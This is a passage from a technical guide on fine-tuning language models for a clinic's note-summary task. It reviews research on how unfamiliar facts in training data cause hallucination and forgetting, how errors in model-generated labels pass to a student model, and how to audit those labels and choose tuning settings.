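| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The MaybeKnown set gave the best result. Training on it gave 69.9% accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 60.1% for the HighlyKnown set, while accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was nearly the same (98.4% and 98.7%). The gain on MaybeKnown questions accounts for about four-fifths of the 3.1-point difference in overall accuracy.

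The training loss suggests a reason, though the study didn't test it. The model already gives the right answer to a HighlyKnown question with high probability, so training on it teaches little beyond the format. With a MaybeKnown question, the right answer competes with plausible wrong ones. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, PaLM 2-S sometimes gave Belmopan, the capital of Belize, instead of Punta Gorda. Training on such questions rewards the model for giving the fact it has stored. Since accuracy improved on new MaybeKnown questions, the model must have learned something more general than the individual answers.

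Training only on well-known facts can also make weaker knowledge harder to retrieve. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on HighlyKnown facts alone, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 16% to 4–5%.

Training only on MaybeKnown facts also has side effects. After Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2-7B, 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category, compared with 9% when they repeated the test on the untuned model. In the merged lower group, 11% of the facts had moved up without being trained on directly, compared with 5% in the repeat test.

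For the clinic, this means facts with mixed results should stay in the training set. With early stopping, the natural mixture, which was about 36% Unknown, did almost as well as the best set, so removing every Unknown fact matters less if the run is short.

### Removing unknown facts or teaching the model to decline

The clinic can delete the Unknown examples, or it can keep them and change their targets. Gekhman and colleagues tried the second option on a set that was half Unknown, replacing the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". They reported accuracy only on the test questions that the model answered, and this accuracy was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. The table converts their figures into shares of all test questions.

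| Target for Unknown examples | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half, but it lowered correct answers by 4 to 7 points. A clinic should usually accept that loss, because a reader can look up a missing expansion but may not notice a wrong one.

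This result fits the experiments by Kang and colleagues described earlier, in which the answers a model was trained to give to unfamiliar examples determined whether it guessed or declined to answer when asked unfamiliar questions.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, a guess could never score worse, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model gave that answer more often instead.

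Kang and colleagues measured familiarity with less computation than SliCK. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They warn that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and is less informative about those the model partly knows.

Long answers are harder to relabel, because a good target has to leave out the unknown details and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues note that such targets can be expensive to collect. Abbreviations are easier for the clinic to handle. If its model doesn't know one, the target can copy it from the note without expanding it. The clinic can also add a glossary to the prompt, as long as the finished system will receive the same glossary. Either change grounds the target, so the example no longer teaches a new fact.

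### How the damage spreads across types of fact and wordings

The effect of an unknown fact also depends on the other examples in the dataset. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* using 3,000 invented people, which let them control exactly what the model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. The researchers first further pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people to make their facts known, and left the other 1,000 unknown.

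They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact. When every example of one type was about unknown people, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on real-world questions fell as well.

Dang and colleagues next varied the share of unknown examples within one type of question from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy fell slowly until unknown examples were in the majority. When they removed the known examples, accuracy dropped sharply even with only a few unknown ones left. They conclude that a small number of new facts can do a lot of harm when the model sees no known facts of the same type. Part of the difference may simply be that removing the known examples left the model with much less practice on that type of question.

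Abbreviations that only the clinic's staff use would be a type in which everything is new to the model. Adding some standard abbreviations in the same format might reduce the harm. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, known examples helped more when added at the end of training than when mixed in throughout.

Product documentation can consist almost entirely of new terms. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on questions and answers about the Lamini software library, drawn from a collection of 1,260 pairs. GPT-4 graded 44% of the test answers as correct, 38% as correct with extra details and 18% as wrong. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. The study didn't vary the share of new terms, so it can't show that those terms caused the extra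 details or the errors.

Dang and colleagues also asked whether the harm spreads through similar wording or similar meaning. They trained models on reasoning tasks with unknown facts, then tested them on variants of those tasks.

| Test task compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
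| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording and meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Wording mattered far more than meaning, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that templates could make the problem worse. Prompts from one template share much of their wording, so unknown facts in some of them could affect the answers to the others. The researchers didn't test whether training on more templates would limit the damage.

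The researchers suggest that training on unknown facts leads to errors by changing the models' attention. After this training, the models attended less to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state, the errors became less severe on both the affected type of question and real-world questions. This supports attention as a contributing cause.

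### When one new text affects unrelated answers

Training on a single text can change what a model writes about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

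The researchers call this priming. They measured it by giving the model other prompts on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand, and comparing the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

The score is a ratio, so a word can have a high score and still be rare. For example, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a score of 100.

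The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave a text's keyword, in context, before learning that text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after a model had seen a text only three times, even with 20 training steps between presentations, so a rare value in the clinic's data could have an effect within three epochs.

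As a quick first check, the clinic can run each prompt and target through the base model once and list the slot values with a probability below 0.001. A rare drug named in the note should usually pass because the model can copy it, but one that appears only in the target will be flagged. The threshold comes from deliberately strange texts, so the list is only a guide to what a person should read first.

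Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce priming by rewriting the 48 texts that caused the most of it, adding intermediate descriptions that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The result supports the idea that surprise drives priming, but the researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

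### How a new fact can interfere with an old one

Kaplan and colleagues offer an explanation for the loss of old facts. They first reproduced the main finding with a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown ones. Without the Unknown facts, it stayed near 96%. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions, which cover partly known facts, fell about 21 points from its level before tuning, compared with 13 points for HighlyKnown ones.

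The researchers considered three possible causes. The model might run out of room for facts, learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, or have new facts interfere with similar old ones. To compare these, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

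The model learned all the new facts, whether they used name-like places or random identifiers. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, whether the model learned a thousand new facts or a million. If limited capacity were the cause, the losses would have been similar in both cases.

The researchers then replaced one or two parts of each name-like word with pieces of random identifiers and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind. Before training, they measured similarity as the cosine between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

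| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss grew with each step in similarity, but the answers made little difference. In a separate test with a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for random identifiers, whether the model learned to pair them with real countries, invented countries or random labels.

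Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a matrix that links subjects to answers:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

Here k_x is the key, the vector that represents subject x inside the model, and u_f(x) is the output vector for that subject's answer. To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and picks the answer whose output vector fits the result best.

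One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, adds a similar term to W. It changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

δ = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, the angle brackets denote a dot product, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The first dot product determines which answers gain or lose score. The second is the overlap between the new and old subjects, which determines how much of the change reaches the old subject. If training links Bergadena to Greece, Greece's score also rises for Milan, because the two subjects' keys are similar. If the overlap were zero, Milan's answer wouldn't change.

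Many small changes add up. For M new facts, the accumulated overlap S is M times the mean squared overlap with the old subject. The chance of forgetting rises with

η √(S/d) / m

where d is the number of dimensions in the key and m is the margin by which the correct answer led its nearest rival before tuning. A small margin would explain why partly known facts suffered more.

The formula is only a rough guide, because the measured similarities don't fit it directly. With a similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 202,500. For ten thousand name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000, even with perfect overlap. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Part of the measured similarity may be common to all inputs and have no effect on recall.

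The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer. Neither assumption held in the experiments, where the internal representations moved and many facts had the same country as their answer. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, meant to predict which conditions cause more forgetting but not how much forgetting occurs.

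### Learned guessing and interference can both occur

Kang and colleagues explain what a model does with questions it could never answer, and Kaplan and colleagues explain why it fails on questions it used to answer. Both explanations could apply to the clinic's model. After tuning on unknown abbreviations, it might invent expansions for other unfamiliar ones because it learned to guess from its targets. It might also get a familiar abbreviation wrong because a similar new one interfered with it.

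The accounts conflict only over why the model loses old knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that their model had learned to give answers its knowledge didn't support, as a general behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues' results with random identifiers count against this, because their model learned just as many unsupported answers but forgot almost nothing. Training on places with name-like labels also shifted the model's internal representations of real places about twice as far as training on identifiers did.

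However, a model can easily tell a random identifier from a real city, so it might have learned to guess only for identifiers. The graded results fit this explanation too, since a guessing habit could also spread more readily to names that more closely resemble the invented ones. To distinguish guessing from interference, researchers could use training data that links every invented place resembling Milan to Greece and a much larger number of other places to Peru. If the model then got Milan wrong, interference would tend to produce the answer Greece, while a general habit of guessing would favour Peru.

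This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Training the model to answer "I don't know" changes what it guesses but still adds new associations, which could spread to similar subjects that the model knows. This may be one reason Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model gave fewer correct answers. Deleting the unknown facts, or grounding them, avoids both problems. If a team needs its model to learn the new facts, it can use training methods such as self-distillation, covered in a later section, to limit interference.

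The clinic should also test the tuned model on some facts that the base model always gets right and that were kept out of training. If the tuned model gets them wrong, it has lost knowledge. A test made up only of unfamiliar abbreviations couldn't reveal that loss.

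## What silver and synthetic labels pass on to the model

A larger model wrote 800 of the clinic's 1,000 targets, and some will still be wrong after the team has checked them against the notes and the base model's knowledge. The harm from these errors depends largely on whether they follow a pattern. Here, "labeller" means the model that writes the labels, and "student" means the model that trains on them.

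### Errors that average out and errors that become rules

Suppose 10% of the silver follow-up values are wrong. The errors could be random and spread over all kinds of notes, or they could all come from one misreading. For example, a tenth of the notes might say "f/u PRN", meaning that the patient should return only if needed, and the labeller might always write "two weeks" for them.

The student can learn the misreading as a rule, because the same words in the note always come with the same wrong target. It can't learn random slips that way. About 90% of the targets for notes that say "review in five weeks" are right and the wrong ones vary, so greedy decoding still produces the most common target, "five weeks".

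A student that learned every predictable pattern and nothing else would score as follows on new notes.

| Labeller's errors | Student scored against silver | Student scored against gold |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% of cases | 100% | 90% |
| A random 10% of cases | 90% | 100% |

The worse student scores higher on the silver test because the test counts a repeated misreading as correct and penalizes the other student for not reproducing unpredictable errors.

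Real students fall between these extremes. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces even random errors in proportion to their frequency, as the earlier derivation showed. A rare value may also have only two or three examples, so one error can make a wrong target as common as the right one. According to the analysis in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), the student predicts a class correctly when the right label is more frequent than any single wrong label by a certain margin. By that standard, labels that are only 45% right can be enough if the errors are spread over eleven values at 5% each. If the other 55% all go to one wrong value, the student learns that value instead.

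Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They tuned Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that picks one of several named options, on 2,818 examples written by a language model. They did this with and without corrupting some of the training labels, then tested on 1,065 clean examples. Without corruption, accuracy was 86.9%.

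| Corrupted training labels | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, each replaced by its most confusable rival | −7.4 |

Errors that followed a pattern reduced performance more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. The researchers roughly estimate that the 2,818 examples were as useful as about 1,100 clean ones when 20% had random errors, and about 455 when 20% had patterned errors. Each row is a single run, and the interval for 10% random errors runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so those errors may also have reduced performance slightly. Unlike the random errors, the patterned errors were concentrated on one option, and that option was a plausible mistake. No run tested the effects of these two differences separately.

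Random errors did more harm in a smaller dataset. With half of the examples, 20% random errors lowered the score by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the full dataset. The clinic has even fewer examples, so it shouldn't assume that a 10% error rate is harmless.

Spelling mistakes in the targets do less harm than wrong labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), wrong labels reduced performance more than grammatical or typing errors did in all three model families tested.

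### Where a labeller's patterns come from

In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) had six language models tag posts, news and council speeches about homelessness, using 16 categories. People had labelled 1,698 of the texts. All six models overused the tag "not in my backyard", meaning opposition to shelters or housing nearby. People gave this tag to 2.5% of the texts, while GPT-4.1 used it 4.0 percentage points more often and Qwen 2.5 7B 27.4 points more often.

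The researchers then examined 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly given the tag. About 90% contained words about housing or homelessness, compared with 72% of the texts that every model had correctly left untagged. A third contained a question mark, compared with a tenth of the correctly untagged texts. Verbs of opposition were rarer in the wrongly tagged texts than in those that did express opposition. Karr and colleagues conclude that the models mistake mentions of housing for objections to it.

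These correlations don't prove which words caused the errors, but a student model could easily learn such cues. A clinical labeller might similarly record diabetes whenever a note mentions a glucose test.

The prevalence gap is the difference between how often a labeller uses a label and how often people do. It is a good first check because a team can compute it from counts alone, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a labeller that overlooks ten real follow-up dates and invents ten others has a gap of zero.

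### The gap between silver and gold scores

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) measured a student model against both kinds of label. Given a car advert and one feature from the manufacturer's catalogue, the model had to extract the words that mention the feature or report that there were none. Gemini 3.6 Flash produced the silver labels, and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, was tuned with LoRA on those labels alone.

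The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted mentions that are correct) and recall (the share of real mentions that the model extracts).

| Model | Scored against | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Silver labels | 68.4% |
| Student | Human gold labels | 55.2% |
| Labeller | Human gold labels | 70.2% |

A team with only silver labels would have reported 68.4%. The 13-point drop on gold labels looks like the gap in the worked case above, but Ventirozos and colleagues caution that the silver and gold scores come from different adverts, so the gold adverts may have been harder. They attribute only about one point of the drop to the mix of common and rare features.

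The gold labels also contain errors. The researchers audited 60 disagreements between the student and the gold labels, and in about a third, the gold label was wrong. In one, the student had linked the feature "Immobiliser" to the word "Immobiliser" in the advert, and the annotator had not. The true gap is therefore smaller than the measured one, by an unknown amount.

The 15-point gap between the student and the labeller is not a like-for-like comparison either. The labeller was given mentions that people had already marked and only had to match them to the catalogue, while the student had to find the mentions itself.

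The clinic can avoid the first problem by running its labeller on the 400 held-out notes. Each note then has a gold and a silver label, and the clinic can score the student against both. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) similarly reports the labeller's agreement with people separately from the student's agreement with the labeller, because the two figures measure different stages.

A more direct measure uses only the notes that the labeller got wrong. Say there are 40, and the student gives the labeller's wrong value for 30 of them. If the base model gave that value for only 5 of those 30, the student probably learned the other 25 errors from its labels.

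### When more silver labels stop helping

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained a small classifier, RoBERTa-base, on four tasks, using either gold labels or labels from Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on gold test labels, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Gold labels | 3B labeller | 7B labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
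| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories (Ecommerce) | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political stance (Manifestos) | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Offensive tweets (Toxic) | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

Silver labels were almost as good as gold for film reviews, but with the smaller labeller they were 30 points worse for product categories. The larger labeller removed most of that loss but did worse on the tweets, so a team can't choose a labeller by size alone.

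Accuracy also understates the losses in rare classes. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, fell from 79.4 to 41.9 on political stance with the 3B labeller. Lu and Smith inspected the errors and found that both the labeller and the student did consistently worse on rare classes.

Students trained on silver labels were also less stable. The five runs trained on gold product labels gave identical answers for 95% of test items, compared with 70% for those trained on the 3B labels.

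To explain why the silver-trained models stopped improving early as data increased, Lu and Smith split the student's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true distribution of answers for a given input, P_S is the labeller's and P̂ is the student's. More silver labels shrink the second term, because they bring the student closer to the labeller, but they leave the first term unchanged. If the clinic doubles its silver notes, it also doubles the number of examples that turn "f/u PRN" into "two weeks".

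These labellers are small, older models. Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as labellers improve. It can also matter little when the task is easy, as with the film reviews.

Writing the inputs with a model adds another source of error, because the generated texts may not resemble real ones. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on fully synthetic texts in 11 languages with classifiers trained on the same number of real texts. Even with the best generation method for each task, the classifiers trained on synthetic texts had macro-F1 scores about 5 points lower for recognising users' intents, 7 for sentiment and 10 for topics. Having a model review the generated examples and reject bad ones usually helped. The clinic avoids this source of error because its visit notes are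 real.

### Correct labels that the student can't support

A correct silver label can still teach the student to fabricate. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, asked LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters the same TriviaQA questions and built a training set from each model's results. The target was the correct answer if the model had given it, and "I don't know" otherwise. They then tuned the 7B model on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

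| Source of the training set | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

The figures are averages over training runs of one to five epochs. In runs of equal length, training on the larger model's set increased wrong answers by an average of 125% and correct answers by 11%.

Wee and Baghdadi attribute this to a knowledge mismatch. The 13B model knows facts that the 7B model doesn't, so the 13B set contains more of what the previous section called unknown examples, and these teach the 7B model to guess. The counts fit that explanation. The model tuned on the 13B set answered about 1,570 more questions but got only half of the extra ones right, while the other model was right on 91% of the questions it answered.

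The larger model's set also contained fewer "I don't know" targets, because that model got more questions right. The student may have learned to decline less often regardless of which facts the targets contained. A third set, with as many "I don't know" targets as the small model's set but assigned to different questions, would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used only one pair of models.

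So however good the labeller is, the clinic needs to run the previous section's knowledge check on its own base model, as well as auditing whether the labels are correct.

### Training on deliberately wrong answers

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per run and varied the share of deliberately wrong answers from 10% to 90%. A language model then graded each tuned model's answers to about 100 questions per field. The table shows how many answers it graded as poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

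| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The paper's abstract says that 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. The counts in the table support the results section.

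The abstract's claim fits the top grade better. With 10% wrong answers in the training data, the number of "excellent" answers fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 92 to 42 in health. However, the study has no model tuned on correct answers only, and its "100% correct" point is the untuned GPT-4o. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 25% hardly changed these numbers (14 in finance and 44 in health). The drop may therefore come from tuning itself, for example because the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own.

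After training on data that was 90% obviously wrong, one model recommended pouring water on burning oil, and another advised a student to put all their savings into high-risk stocks. Such advice is recognisably bad whatever the question, so a model may learn it as a general way of answering. Ordinary label noise, such as when a labeller misreads "f/u PRN", looks quite different because the summary is normal except for one wrong field.

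The researchers also appear to have mixed in the wrong answers at random. In that respect the wrong answers resemble random errors, because the model cannot tell from the question whether the answer will be right or wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about a labeller that is always wrong on the same 10% of notes.

Subtly wrong answers, which are closer to real labelling errors, seemed to do less harm. When they made up 75% of the training data, 3 of the model's 50 finance answers were poor or dangerous. But subtle errors are also harder for a grading model to detect, so this result may understate the harm.

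### When silver labels beat a small gold set

The alternative to silver labels is often a gold set too small to train on. Karr and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a text classifier, on 70% of their 1,698 gold texts, and separately on 48,389 texts with silver labels from GPT-4.1. Its macro-F1 on gold test labels was 25.5 after training on gold and 35.2 after training on silver.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions used different test splits. The benefit also depended on the model being trained. RoBERTa, an older classifier, scored 18.8 with gold labels and 18.3 with silver labels. Tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on the silver labels raised its micro-F1 from 42.7 to 57.7 but lowered its macro-F1 from 28.3 to 26.8. Micro-F1 pools all decisions and so depends mostly on common labels, while macro-F1 averages the scores for each label equally.

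The small gold set was still useful for calibration. The researchers used half of it to set the score a model must reach before each tag applies. The tuned models then used "not in my backyard" about as often as people did, with gaps of no more than 3 points. A few hundred gold labels can thus correct a labeller's tendency to overuse a tag, but not its individual mistakes.

A student can outperform its labeller. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier work in which a GPT-4-level model, trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One proposed explanation is that training stops before the student has fully learned the labeller's errors. The worked case at the start is a worst case because it assumed that the student learns every pattern.

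The clinic's student is weaker than its labeller, so it has less knowledge to help it resist errors. But its base model may still interpret "f/u PRN" correctly, and a short training run might not change that. In *CliniCIRCA*, too, a large silver set worked better than a small amount of gold data. The clinic has only 200 gold targets, so it has good reason to use silver labels if its labeller passes the checks below.

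### Comparing the labeller with people

A score against gold is hard to interpret alone, because people also disagree with each other. The usual benchmark is therefore the agreement between two people on the same task. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after allowing for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers judged whether silver topic labels were correct and agreed 94.9% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.56. Both had accepted about 94% of the labels, so they would have agreed about 88% of the time by chance.

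Ventirozos and colleagues gave their labeller the same mentions and lists of candidate features that people had received. Agreement (kappa) was 0.68 between the labeller and a person, measured on 1,301 tasks, and 0.64 between two people, measured on 108. Because the samples differ, the researchers claim only that the labeller is as reliable as one more human annotator. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the labeller did not meet that standard. Three people reached a kappa of 0.71, and adding the model as a fourth rater lowered it to 0.61.

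Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. The clinic could apply it to a simple question, such as whether a note contains a follow-up date:

1. Collect at least three human labels for each of about 100 notes.
2. Draw a random sample of the notes, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
3. Measure the agreement among the human labels. Then replace one label per note with the model's and measure again.
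4. Repeat this several hundred times.
5. Accept the labeller if the loss of agreement stays within a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so agreement may fall to about 0.67. An earlier procedure, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each annotator and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. Unlike the newer test, it requires the same people to label every item.

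Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as labellers on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is very low.

A labeller that passes agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, so the test can't detect errors that people share. It can also miss errors in rare classes. If the labeller always misreads a drug that occurs in 1% of notes, its overall agreement hardly changes.

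### What filters and validation let through

Many teams keep only the silver labels the labeller is confident in. Macko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, trained a model to detect belief in conspiracy theories and used it to label more comments. He kept a label only if the model's probability for "yes" was at least 0.99 or at most 0.01. The training set grew from 3,643 to 4,456 examples. The system's variants scored too close together to show whether the filter helped.

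A filter like this discards difficult inputs, which are often the unusual ones. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 800 silver notes mention a rarely prescribed drug, and the filter discards the 160 notes with the least confident labels, including 30 of those 40. The drug's share of the silver data falls from 5% to 1.6%. The filter keeps the "f/u PRN" errors because the labeller makes them with full confidence.

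Sending doubtful labels to a clinician keeps those notes in the training set. Lu and Smith tried two versions of this with the 7B labeller. In the first, they replaced the labels with the lowest confidence scores with gold ones, which didn't improve accuracy on product categories or political stance. In the second, they ran the labeller several times with different examples in the prompt and put gold labels on the items whose labels changed. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.1% on product categories and from 71.5% to 81.6% on political stance. Part of this gain comes from the added gold labels, so discarding the same items might achieve much less.

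A second model can also check the first, but the two may share errors. Khan and Misri's examples had all passed a blind check, in which a model had to pick the intended answer without being told which it was. A model from another family still disagreed with 3.5% of the held-out labels. When it disagreed, it tended to choose an answer easily confused with the intended one, which suggests that the remaining errors were partly systematic.

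Labels can look much more accurate when models check them than when they are compared with human labels. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 1,445 of the links in *Auto-Features* and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them, respectively, but the labeller's precision against human gold labels was 77.3%. The true error rate is unclear because the samples differed and the gold labels lacked some valid links. The two models also checked only the links that the labeller had made, so their review could not detect those it had missed. Its recall against the gold labels was 64.2%.

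Automatic validation takes less work but catches fewer kinds of error. Ventirozos and colleagues' software rejected any link to a feature that was not on the list given to the labeller, which removed 3 links in 10,928 records. The clinic could similarly reject a summary with a missing field. However, a link to the wrong feature would pass if that feature were on the list, just as the earlier search for numbers and dates passes a figure that the note uses for something else.

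### Auditing by template and rare class

The last step is to have people check a sample of the silver labels, but a plain random sample can miss the worst ones. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), one author relabelled 250 case notes and agreed with 69% of the silver labels. Agreement was 94% for transport needs but only 2 out of 10 for the catch-all category "other".

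The clinic should therefore sample each template separately. If its silver targets use the templates in the same proportions as the whole dataset, only 16 silver targets use template D, and a random sample of 100 silver targets would include about two of those. A stratified audit might look like this:

| Template | Silver targets | Audited | With an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
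| B | 160 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| C | 64 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| D | 16 | 16 | 8 | 50% |

The audit found errors in 21 of 148 targets, or 14%, but that figure gives too much weight to C and D. Multiplying each rate by the number of silver targets it applies to gives a total of about 60 errors in 800, or 7.5%. The clinic also needs the separate rates, because the overall figure doesn't show that half of the handover summaries are wrong.

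Rare values need their own sample too. A random audit of 100 notes has a 37% chance of missing a drug that occurs in 1% of notes. For a label that applies to about 5% of items, Karr and colleagues suggest auditing about 200, which yields around ten positive examples. For rarer labels, they advise checking every positive example and matched negative ones. The clinic should find notes with rare values by searching the notes' text, because searching the silver targets would miss the cases that the labeller overlooked.

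Clinicians should label at least part of the sample without seeing the silver answer. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* notes that its reviewers corrected existing labels to save time, which may have anchored their judgements. With no new labelling, the clinic can also run the labeller on the 200 training notes for which clinicians have already written targets and compare the results.

The right repair depends on the pattern of errors. Random errors have to be corrected one by one, but a repeated misreading requires a better labelling prompt and new labels for every affected note. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), training methods that compensate for bad labels worked best when they matched the labeller's errors, and no type of error was common to all labellers. An audit of one labeller is therefore a poor guide to another's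 errors, and Karr and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the model, the prompt or the set of categories changes.

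## Choosing training settings for a small dataset

Once the clinic has repaired its training targets, the training settings determine how much the model learns from them and how much of its earlier ability it loses. Before choosing these settings, the clinic should check whether it needs to fine-tune at all.

### Getting the format without tuning

The clinic can get four fields in a fixed order without changing the model's weights. It can put a few example notes, each with its finished summary, in the prompt ahead of the new note. It can also use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break a schema. If the model lacks facts, such as local abbreviations, retrieval software can add them to the prompt.

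Each method has a drawback. Sample summaries make every prompt longer, and retrieval can fetch the wrong entry. A schema controls only the form of the output. If it requires a date and the note has none, the model has to invent one, so the clinic's schema has to accept "not stated".

The main reason to try these methods first is that tuning can weaken a model's other abilities. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned open models on four customer tasks at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. After the longest runs, scores on the trained task rose by 0.32 to 0.66 for three tasks, but hardly at all for the fourth, where the base model already did well. Training on one task lowered scores on the others by 0.05 to 0.44. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in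 general abilities. Such losses matter when a request needs both the trained skill and a general one, for example if a colleague asks for the usual summary without the medication.

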